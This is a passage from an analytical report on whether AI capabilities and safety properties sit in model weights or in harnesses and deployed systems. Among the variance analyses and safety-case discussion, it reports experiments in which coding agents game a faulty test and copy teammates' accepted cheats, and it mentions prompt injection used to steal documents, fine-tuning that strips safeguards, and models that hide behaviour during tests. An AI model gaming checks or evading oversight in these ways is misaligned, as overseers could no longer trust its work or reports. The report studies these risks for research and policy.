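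The first harness, H1, simply appended each step to a growing history, with no retries after a failed tool call. H2 summarised older steps, retrieved the relevant ones, returned clearer error messages and retried up to three times. H3 added a self-check at every step, a detector for repeated actions and the ability to roll back to an earlier state. All three allowed 50 steps. The scores are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs:

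| Model | H1 | H2 | H3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The formula S(m, h) = μ + a(m) + b(h) + c(m, h) from the start of this report splits each score into parts. GLM-5.1 in H3, for example, gets the overall average of 58.11, plus 0.06 for the model, 5.06 for the harness and 2.28 for the combination, which makes 65.5 after rounding. Squaring each kind of part and averaging over the nine cells divides up the variance:

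| Source | Variance in squared points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 16.67 | 88% |
| Model | 0.56 | 3% |
| Interaction | 1.81 | 9% |
| Total | 19.04 | 100% |

The harness variance (16.67) is about 30 times the model variance (0.56), but Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 7.8. They averaged the variance of each model's scores across the three harnesses, which gives 18.48, and the variance of the three models' scores within each harness, which gives 2.37. As *MedicalHarness* (2026) points out, both averages include the interaction between model and harness, such as a model doing unusually well in one harness. The interaction adds 1.81 to each variance, which lowers the ratio. The 7.8 would be easy to misread because Zhang and colleagues use the same two labels elsewhere in their paper for the harness and model terms without the interaction.

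Both ratios are valid, but they measure different things. The 7.8 compares how much a typical model's score moves between harnesses with how much scores in a typical harness move between models. The 30 compares only the average effects of harness and model. *MedicalHarness* uses a "harness share" that adds the interaction to the harness effect, which for this grid would be 97%. A "model share" calculated the same way would be 12%, and the two add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

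The 88% is the harness's share of the variance in scores, not its share of the capability. All three networks here were good at programming, so the differences between them explained little of the variance. If Zhang and colleagues had put UNIFORM into H3, the pair would have solved nothing.

The logs support this reading. In H1, a model often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. Zhang and colleagues conclude that H2 controlled the process better but did not make the model more knowledgeable. H3 improved results further by catching failed edits and useless test commands before the agent submitted its work. Much of what the better harnesses did was help the model complete repairs with skills it already had.

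### Sharing out one improvement

Suppose a company switches from Kimi K2.6 in H1 to GLM-5.1 in H3, and its score rises from 52.0 to 65.5. The company can't tell from those two scores alone how much of the 13.5-point gain came from the new model. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes more generally that a comparison that changes both the model and the harness cannot isolate the effect of the harness. The grid has the scores for the other two pairings, but the share attributed to the model still depends on which change is counted first.

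| Order | Credit to the model | Credit to the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 52.5 − 52.0 = 0.5 | 65.5 − 52.5 = 13.0 |
| Harness first | 65.5 − 60.5 = 5.0 | 60.5 − 52.0 = 8.5 |
| Average of the two | 2.75 | 10.75 |

Game theorists call the averaged credit the *Shapley value*. Its shares always add up to the total improvement, but here that means splitting equally the 4.5 points that appear only when GLM-5.1 and H3 are together. An equal split is a reasonable convention for dividing a bonus between two teams, but it doesn't show where the 4.5 points came from.

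The order of the changes can even determine whether the model's measured effect is positive or negative. Moving from GLM-5.1 in H1 to Kimi in H2 raises the score by 6.5 points. Changing the model first, while still using H1, lowers the score by half a point, but changing it after the move to H2 raises the score by 2.5 points. Whether Kimi is an upgrade therefore depends on which harness the company will be using.

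### How far to trust the grid

The model variance is small partly because of the study's design. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with almost the same scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). This was legitimate because their thesis covers only comparable models, but it nearly guaranteed that differences between models would explain little of the variation in results. If a hypothetical fourth model scored 20 points below the average in every harness, the model variance would rise from 0.56 to about 75, while the harness variance would stay at 16.67. Zhang and colleagues also concede that harnesses affect the leaderboard they used to judge comparability.

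H1 also raises the ratio of harness variance to model variance, because it is deliberately bare. It never retries a failed tool call, and few companies would sell such an agent. Without H1, the harness variance falls to 6.67, and the ratio falls from the 7.8 that Zhang and colleagues report to about 3.3. The harness still accounts for more variance than the model, but any such ratio describes only the models and harnesses in the sample. Nobody has defined a representative sample of harnesses, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

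Sampling error could also explain the gaps between models. The two runs of each combination always agreed to within one task, which is remarkably close given how much scores have varied between runs in other studies. But agreement on the same 100 tasks is little evidence of how the models would score on another 100. When Liu and Han changed the model, the outcome changed on 26% of their hard tasks. If two models here disagreed as often, the gap between their scores in a single run would have a standard error of about 5 points. No two models in the grid differ by more than that in any harness.

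A small amount of error could produce the interaction and model variances. If each cell had an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, chance alone would produce, on average, an interaction variance of about 1.8 and a model variance of about 0.9, compared with the observed 1.81 and 0.56. The harness variance of 16.67 is far too large to explain this way, and every model improved at each step from H1 to H3.

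Zhang and colleagues rely partly on ranking reversals. For each pair of models and each pair of harnesses, they checked whether switching harnesses changed which model did better, and it did in six of nine comparisons. Six is the maximum, because a pair of models has only two possible orders, so at least two of the three harnesses must agree. But if the three models were ranked at random in each harness, six reversals would still occur 47% of the time. Models that were about equally good would often produce such reversals, so they are weak evidence that particular models suit particular harnesses.

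A wider choice of models can reverse the main result. Liu and Han cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, in which one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses, while twelve models' scores in one harness spanned 16.8. Twelve normally distributed scores would typically span only about 1.4 times as much as five, so changing the model did make more difference than changing the harness. The grid therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its paper's title might suggest. A buyer choosing among a few similar models may gain more from a better harness than from deliberating over which model to use.

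### Elicitation

*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, the harness and the computing budget. An *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance testers get with little effort and the performance they get with a lot.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a simple harness with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, which stopped after 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this harness, and 62.2% with the best public harness known to use the same model. They therefore made separate forecasts for January 2026, of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, which they attribute to people having spent far less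 effort on that benchmark. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends on how much effort people have made so far, and a small gap may just reflect a lack of effort.

The word "elicitation" may oversimplify, because it implies that the network already had all the capability behind the 62.2%. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the best harnesses typically used more computation or gave the model more options, and they often included knowledge of the benchmark. Extra computation may bring out what a network can already do. Built-in knowledge is more like the calculator, because any replacement for that part of the harness would have to contain information about the tasks. Nobody has worked out how many of the 29 points came from each.

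Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison, with hypotheses registered in advance. Five models answered GAIA's web-research questions in three harnesses, with three attempts at each question. One used the simple ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. These are some of the results on the harder questions, as percentages of all attempts:

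| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The headline gap, for Opus, was 28 points, but that figure excludes attempts spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's interface. With those counted as failures, as in the table, the gap is 14. Starace points out that ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Opus's scores with the other two harnesses, which had identical tools, differed by only about 4 points. The large gap could be due as much to the tools as to how the harness organised the work.

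Haiku gives cleaner evidence, because its scores in the two harnesses with identical tools are 20 points apart, and the gap grows when failed attempts are left out. Writing the whole plan first seems to have hurt Haiku and helped Gemini, which did best that way. Gemini also trailed GPT-5.5 in ReAct but led when planning first, though neither lead is large for 86 questions. In a statistical test, the effect of the harness differed between models, which is much better evidence of interaction than Zhang and colleagues' count of reversals.

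Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among Anthropic's models, that prediction failed on the harder questions, where Opus gained at least as much as the weaker models once the spoiled attempts were removed. Whether elicitation matters more as models improve is also uncertain, because the tools differed.

### Can abilities simply be added?

If harnesses suited all models equally, testers could rate the two separately and predict any combination. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried this with *item response theory*, the statistical method behind many school examinations. They gave each model an ability θ_m, each harness an ability θ_s and each task a difficulty β, and predicted

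P(success) = σ(θ_m + θ_s − β)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. There is no interaction term.

When abilities add in this way, the same difference between harnesses can change two models' success rates by different amounts. Suppose a task has difficulty 1.5 and two harnesses are rated 0.5 and −0.5. A model with ability 2 succeeds 73% of the time in the better harness and 50% in the worse, while a model with ability 4 succeeds 95% and 88% of the time. The better harness adds 23 percentage points for the first model and 7 for the second. Some of the apparent interaction between model and harness in a table of percentages may therefore come from the scale. The scale can't explain a ranking reversal, however, because under this formula the better model has a higher success rate in every harness.

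The formula predicted results for new combinations well. Ge and colleagues held back some pairs of model and harness, though the remaining data included each model and each harness separately. They measured how often the formula gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, it did so 93.0% of the time, compared with 94.9% for a version fitted to all the data.

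That is useful for saving money on tests, but it is weaker evidence against interaction than it looks. Predicting each task's average success rate, with no information about the agent, already scored 85.2%, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Ge and colleagues also tried replacing the sum of the two abilities with whichever was larger. That is a very different theory of how models and harnesses combine, yet the score dropped only from 93.9% to 93.7%. Since the score barely changes between such different theories, it can't be much help in detecting interaction. Each model in the Terminal-Bench data also appeared with only about three harnesses on average, which leaves little chance of seeing a mismatch.

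The estimated abilities help reconcile the conflicting results on whether models or harnesses matter more. Models range from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while harnesses range from −1.1 to 1.5, excluding one very poor one. The model therefore matters far more over several years of progress. But the 15 best models span only about 2 units, less than the harnesses do. This fits both Zhang and colleagues' result for similar models and the opposite result for a wide range of models. The comparison is rough because 46 of the 72 harnesses appear only once, and Ge and colleagues say they can't rate such harnesses accurately.

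Ge and colleagues' rating of Claude Code shows why a harness's ability shouldn't be treated as a fixed quantity. The rating was −0.7, near the bottom, because Claude Opus 4.5 did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in several other harnesses. On CORE-Bench Hard, however, the same model did far better in Claude Code than in the alternatives. They also caution that their additive rule may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

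### Three questions and three right answers

Someone who asks what a model can do may want to know which model is better, what a product does, or what the weights could do at most. Each of these questions has a different answer in the grid from Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Zhang and colleagues accept two ways to remove the harness's effect from a comparison of models: run every model in one stated harness, or vary the harness systematically and report the interaction. In their grid, GPT-5.4 scores highest in harness H1, Kimi K2.6 in H2 and GLM-5.1 in H3. GPT-5.4 has the highest average, and GLM-5.1 has the highest single score. Given the sampling error, the experiment doesn't show which model is best.

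Harding and Sharadin would give each model the conditions that suit it, because identical conditions can handicap one model more than another. This seems right for comparing competence. But a developer with more money can search harder for good conditions, so a fair comparison would also need to match the search effort. If a shared harness is necessary, testers can at least choose one that suits most models. *When Agents Fail* measured how close each harness came to the best result for each of three models, and OpenCode had the highest overall fit.

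A customer choosing a product has no reason to separate the network's capability from the harness's. If the product is Kimi K2.6 in H2, the relevant score is 59.0%, and it doesn't matter that GLM-5.1 would do better in a harness the company doesn't sell. The test should use the product's default settings, leave its safeguards on, and count refusals and abandoned attempts as failures, since propensity matters to a customer as much as capability. For someone buying Claude Fable 5.1, the right Terminal-Bench score is therefore Fable's own, not the higher one for Mythos.

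To judge what a determined person could achieve with the weights, a tester needs to estimate the most the weights could do. The tester should search for the best harness, remove the reasons for refusing and allow a generous but stated budget. A little fine-tuning may also be appropriate. Strictly speaking, fine-tuning creates a new network, but Harding and Sharadin argue that if very little training produces a skill, the original network probably had it already. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the skill is to draw out.

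This search needs a rule about what the harness may contain, because a harness that forwarded every question to a stronger model would make any network look highly capable. The question about replacements helps to set that rule. Retries, memory and a readable tool format are acceptable, but a component that could do the task alone is not. If a security team is worried about a thief who has every tool on the market, though, the test should include tools such as a calculator or a search engine, and the result then describes what the thief could do using the weights and those tools together.

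Even a thorough search over harnesses gives only a lower bound on what a network can do. GLM-5.1's score of 65.5% suggests that its weights can support roughly that level of success on these tasks, and a fourth harness might do better. Trying more harnesses also makes a high score by chance more likely, so a tester who picks the best of 20 should rerun it on fresh tasks before reporting the result.

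## Which safety properties belong to the weights and which to the system

A search for the most a network can do gives a security team some idea of what a thief could achieve with the weights. It doesn't show how the network behaves when nobody is attacking it, or whether anyone would get hurt. People use the word "safe" about all three, and much of the argument over whether safety belongs to models comes from sliding between them:

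- *Tendency* is what a model does, and how often, in a given kind of situation.
- *Potential use* is what someone could accomplish with the model if they tried.
- *Harm* is what happens to people when the model runs in a particular setting.

A network that could explain how to make a nerve agent but always refuses has a dangerous capability and a good tendency. A network that tries to sabotage its work does little harm on a computer where it can't change anything. An honest, helpful network can still contribute to a patient's death if a hospital gives it someone else's records.

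An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, distinguishes a model's potential use to terrorists from its tendency to help them. Capability limits how much a model could help, while guardrails and disposition determine what it shares. In a benchmark the article reports, almost a third of the models' responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing an attack. This result measures tendency, but not how many attacks would succeed only because of the models' help.

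Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how the three fit together. Suppose N people a year try to misuse a model, the model helps each of them with probability h, its help raises their chance of success from s₀ to s₁, and each success does damage d. The extra harm is

N × h × (s₁ − s₀) × d

If 1,000 fraudsters each ask a model for help, the model helps half of them, and its help raises their chance of success by 2 percentage points, then at $10,000 per successful fraud the model adds $100,000 of fraud. Training the model to help only 5% of the time cuts this to $10,000. A spam filter that reduces the rise in success from 2 points to 0.2 has the same effect. But a fraudster who is refused can ask again, which reduces the protection from training but not from the filter. If each request has an independent 5% chance of working, 20 requests give a 64% chance that at least one does.

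### The argument from context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, made the best-known case for putting most defences outside the model. Their argument has three premises:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. The model often lacks that context, and an attacker can deliberately withhold it.
3. Without the context, the model can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

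They conclude that developers can't leave decisions about misuse to the model. Their main example is a phishing email that says a project deadline is urgent and asks the reader to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it, so the only way to stop the model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses are much better placed to catch the fraud.

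Disinformation works similarly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could get accurate news summaries from a perfectly truthful model and add the misleading context afterwards.

They allow some exceptions. AI-made child sexual abuse material is wrong whatever anyone does with it, so models should refuse to produce it, and they put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They originally listed sexual images made without consent too, until a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented. They still think a developer may reasonably make a model refuse all nudes, since this inconveniences honest users far less than refusing all emails. This concession is important because it means a model without context can still prevent misuse if the developer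 is willing to block some innocent requests. For many kinds of misuse, then, the issue is how much that blocking would burden honest users.

They also limit the argument mainly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias, reward hacking and prompt injection (where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads).

The claim that models lack context was stronger in 2024 than it is now. An agent that builds the fake login page, writes the email and collects the passwords has the whole fraud in its context. A careful criminal can divide the job among separate sessions, but many won't take that precaution. Some of the essay's factual claims are also out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about pathogens was already easy to find and that the hard steps were in the laboratory, whereas Anthropic now judges that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help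 a person with basic training make a known weapon. But their reasoning about context doesn't depend on those claims, because most of the questions such a person would ask still concern ordinary biology.

One response is to supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying who users are, for example through their institutions. Software would sort each answer into a risk category and release it only to users with the matching verification. Anthropic similarly offers Mythos to vetted organisations and Fable to everyone else. Both approaches give the context to the software and staff around the network. They therefore solve part of the practical problem where Narayanan and Kapoor said to look.

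In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes skill. This contradicts the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay more than its content. O'Keefe calls safety a model property when the model is a sensible place to intervene, and Narayanan and Kapoor also say that red teaming and aligning models are useful. Developers already use measures at both levels, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides its members' protections into model-level and system-level ones. The remaining disagreement is about how often training the model is the better choice, which depends on how many honest users a refusal would hurt and on what other defences exist.

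### An agent that brings its aims with it

Misalignment raises a different objection. In the phishing example, a person hides a bad intention from the model. If an agent is itself trying to escape oversight, the harm doesn't depend on anyone hiding anything from it, and the agent could have the same aim whether it is deployed in a bank or a hospital.

The Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares models with metal rods. An engineer can rate a rod for a certain load, temperature and length of time, and it then passes or fails for a particular use. Language models have no such specification, so the post argues that calling one safe is meaningless. A commenter agreed that there are "only unsafe applications of that model", but made an exception for "exotic concerns about inner-optimizers", meaning networks that have come to pursue goals of their own. Many safety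 researchers worry most about such networks because, unlike a metal rod, they could behave better when they detect a test.

Safety engineers who insist on context make a similar exception. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) hold that a general-purpose model can't produce harm on its own. Yet they find some tendencies worrying in any context, such as a model hiding its behaviour during tests or undermining oversight. They sensibly distinguish these tendencies from harm, and would not label them "safe" or "unsafe". They want developers to make sure, with high confidence, that models don't behave this way, and then to assess safety once it is known where the model will be used.

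A network can carry a bad tendency into every setting but show it in only a few, which is a good reason to test many. Reward-seeking grew across a range of coding tests during o3's training, but much of Anthropic's training on imitation dilemmas improved behaviour only in situations like the ones it covered.

### What is left after release

Publishing a network's weights separates the network from the developer's system. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can then switch off any filters that come with the weights, and that nobody can monitor all the copies or recall them. When GPT-4o turned out to be sycophantic, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

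*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that a developer can no longer trace abuse to an account, and that a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. Users can also remove the markers that identify AI-generated text and images, and they can accidentally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

If Anthropic published the weights that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share, anyone could run them without the probe, the second classifier, the fallback to an older model and the account monitoring that Anthropic's service applies to Fable. Only the refusals that the network learned in training would remain. Users could also leave out the kind of production harness and system prompt that made attacks on outside systems much rarer in OpenAI's preliminary tests.

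Properties that remain in the weights differ in how easily someone can change them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards in minutes. Missing knowledge seems harder to restore. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole scientific fields can give lasting protection, but filtering out simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, does not. The evidence on knowledge is also disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) attributes the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured to how they represented the network's parameters.

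According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any of these protections, so developers can only hope to make undoing them laborious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to include harmful fine-tuning, though it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

An attacker who fine-tunes the published weights makes a new network, and the original still refuses. Refusals therefore belong to the weights just as much as knowledge does, though they are easier to remove. A developer planning an open release needs to know how difficult it would be to remove a protection, as well as whether it is in the model.

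Closed models share part of this weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Even so, a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, monitor the resulting model and withdraw it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges safeguards much easier to remove from open models. It adds that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so one company's release could make another company's model easier to attack.

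Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that if defences have to be outside the model, open and closed releases might not differ much in safety. This is true of defences that are independent of both the model and its developer. A recipient's spam filter works equally well whether the email came from Claude or from a downloaded model. But a classifier on Anthropic's servers is also outside the model, and it protects nobody from a copy of the model running elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that a closed model's developer has an advantage in monitoring, because it is easier to judge an account from hundreds of queries than from each query alone.

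For the same reason, Tse and colleagues want concern to start at a lower capability level for open releases than for closed ones. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.AI, which releases open models. They note that the largest open models still take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so this risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

They leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That might be expected if an agent's aims are in the weights, and so are the same whoever runs it. The harm could still differ a great deal, because whoever runs the agent also chooses its permissions and monitoring.

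### What safety engineers would ask for

Other industries have long had to decide whether a part is safe before knowing everything about how it will be used. Many require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular application in a particular environment. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at Windscale, and the offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The regulator sets goals, and the company has to argue that it has met them.

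Habli and colleagues favour the method but admit there is little robust evidence that it works as regulation. It can also become a paperwork exercise, a danger highlighted by the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares this tradition with the work of AI companies. *Downstream* safety means starting from a system in use and looking for *hazards*, situations that could lead to harm. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. The same robot in a factory mainly needs a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach. *Upstream* safety means assessing what a general-purpose model can do, whatever its use.

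McDermid and colleagues think the two approaches have to be used together, but they doubt that anyone can do a full analysis without knowing the use. They had trouble analyzing even an electric car motor, because a manufacturer might fit one motor per wheel or a single motor on the rear axle, and each layout could fail differently. They also note that downstream engineers might aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours, while attacks on language models' safeguards can succeed in tens of percent of attempts. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what a successful attack lets someone do.

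Safety cases for frontier AI usually start from the model. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed four kinds of argument, each of which depends on evidence about a different thing:

| Argument | What the developer has to show | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The weights, after thorough elicitation |
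| Control | Existing measures would prevent one | The deployed system |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | The weights, across many settings |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the AI safe | A second AI |

McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of deference because two models trained on the same data may have the same blind spots. Engineers call this a *common mode failure*. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. If the second filter misses half of what gets past the first, 1 in 200 gets past both, which is 50 times as many. Testing each filter separately would show a 1% miss rate in either case.

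The order of the filters also matters. Anthropic says the second classifier in Fable's cybersecurity safeguard checks only the requests that the probe flags, so however accurate that classifier is, it can't catch a request the probe misses.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument connects model tests to harm in use. It links arguments about ethics, the whole system and the model, so that each requirement on the model comes from an identified danger. One example is a small AI that recommends treatment for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can badly hurt a patient. Clinicians made large changes in 3% of cases, while the AI recommended them in 35%. After its developers added the size of the dose change to its inputs and penalised large changes in training, the AI's rate fell to 8%. The developers corrected a property of the weights, but someone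 had to know about intensive care to realise that it was dangerous.

A system can also limit the effects of a model's fault without changing the model. Engineers can put a monitor between a drone's AI and its propellers to block sudden changes of direction. The AI may still produce a bad command, but the drone doesn't carry it out.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise what they call alignment safety cases, which they say tend to argue that a model is safe to release because its developer looked for faults at the end of development and didn't find any. Aerospace engineers do test parts, for example by checking how propellers withstand bird strikes, but they consider an aircraft safe because of decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to start with development and continue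 until the developer retires the system. It should record each hazard, what the developer did about it and what risk remains.

The evidence from post-training supports them. A record of hazards might have led someone at OpenAI to ask whether the thumbs-up reward would make GPT-4o more flattering. But engineers can predict the strength of a wing better than anyone can predict a network's behaviour from its training, so good decisions during development are weaker evidence of safety for a network than for an aircraft.

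Their own short example also has a gap. It limits a model's help with weapons by first training on human preferences and then adding *deliberative alignment*, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Both protections are in the weights, so one round of harmful fine-tuning might remove both.

### Safe agents that cheat together

Analysing each part separately can miss a danger that appears only when the parts interact. For example, an assistant may follow written instructions accurately, and a file tool may send whatever the assistant selects. Both work as designed, yet an attacker could hide instructions in a web page and use the combination to steal private documents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) likewise traces unsafe behaviour to tools, memory and repeated steps, even when the underlying model is well aligned.

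Groups of agents add more ways for this to happen. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Microphysics* that studying isolated models misses risks that arise when one agent's output becomes another's input. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) go further in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, claiming that the pattern of connections between agents, not the weights, determines safety. They describe early judgements that spread through a group whether or not they are correct, and results that depend mainly on which agent goes first.

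In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test how cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. Agents cheated if they made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer it expected.

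In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, record still empty | 33% |
| In a team, only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

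Vaid traced the 33% to the wording of the team instructions rather than to being in a team. One sentence in them said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

The gap between 94% and 4% could be partly because teams with no early cheats had problems that were harder to cheat on. Vaid controlled for this by planting records and varying only their contents. Adding one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The same change took GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

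Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents seem to have found both permission and a method in the record, because it showed working code for a test that no honest program could pass.

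The habit of cheating also carried over to a new problem whose record was empty. Within the same conversation, the cheating rate on the new problem was 70% for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

A warning in the team chat worked well if it came before any cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did when it contained an accepted one. A note that an honest agent left in the record barely helped. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 78 of 84 agents copied it despite the note, compared with 81 of 84 without a note.

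Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Every network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and no submission had a label. On one programming problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, or to only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a planted cheater did not always lead others to cheat.

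Vaid concludes that tests of isolated agents miss this kind of misalignment, because the same weights behaved differently in a group. That is true of tests that give the agent only its task, but agents can copy an accepted cheat without a real group. In many of the experiments, the "teammate" was text in a file. Agents also copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. A tester with one network and a made-up record could have found this tendency.

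The tendency to cheat when shown an accepted cheat can therefore reasonably be attributed to the weights. The group alone can't explain the cheating, because Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently when given the same kind of task and record. This doesn't show that Claude models generally resist. In another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's own tasks were also all programming problems with a faulty test.

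How far cheating spreads, by contrast, does depend on the group. As a simplified example, suppose each cheater leads each agent that sees its work to cheat with probability p, and then stops. A cheater whose work k agents can see produces k × p new cheaters on average, so cheating tends to die out if k × p is below 1 and to grow at first if it is above 1. With p = 10%, a cheater seen by six neighbours produces 0.6 new cheaters on average, while one in a team of 16 where everyone sees everyone else's work produces 1.5. The same weights would therefore be fairly safe in the first arrangement but not in the second. But if the weights made p zero, cheating wouldn't spread in any arrangement, so Bajaj and colleagues are wrong to leave the weights out.

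### Where each property sits

The properties below are ordered from those that belong most clearly to the weights to those that depend most on the surrounding system. Testing one property often gives weak evidence about the others.

| Property | Where it sits | A test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that could help an attacker | Weights | Remove refusals and search for the network's best performance |
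| How hard that knowledge is to restore after filtering | Weights, relative to an attacker's data and budget | Fine-tune on the missing subject and measure the cost |
| Refusing harmful requests | Weights, but easy to remove | Attack the network without its classifiers; for an open release, fine-tune it first |
| Evading oversight, or cheating when it seems permitted | Weights, though only some settings bring it out | Vary the setting, including made-up records of other agents' work |
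| Staying within the task as an agent | Weights together with the harness, prompt and permissions | Run the same weights with and without the production setup |
| Blocking dangerous exchanges | The developer's safeguards | Attack the whole product and count what every layer misses |
| Catching repeated abuse and withdrawing a faulty model | The company that runs the service | Create test accounts that misbehave, and rehearse a withdrawal |
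| Spread of cheating among agents | Weights together with the connections between agents | Run the actual group with a planted cheater |
| Injury from a wrong dose | The hospital, its staff and the AI together | Trace each hazard through the real procedure, then monitor results |
| Losses from phishing | Mostly criminals, email filters and recipients | Compare losses with and without the model's help |

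## What to test, disclose and regulate

A refusal learned in training, a classifier on a server and a hospital's dosing procedure can each prevent harm, but a law must specify what it applies to and whom to fine. It can attach a duty to the weights, the deployed system or the developer. Testers and companies that publish results make the same choice, with less at stake. Under several of the main rules, one of the three determines who must comply and another determines what they must do.

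### Counting operations

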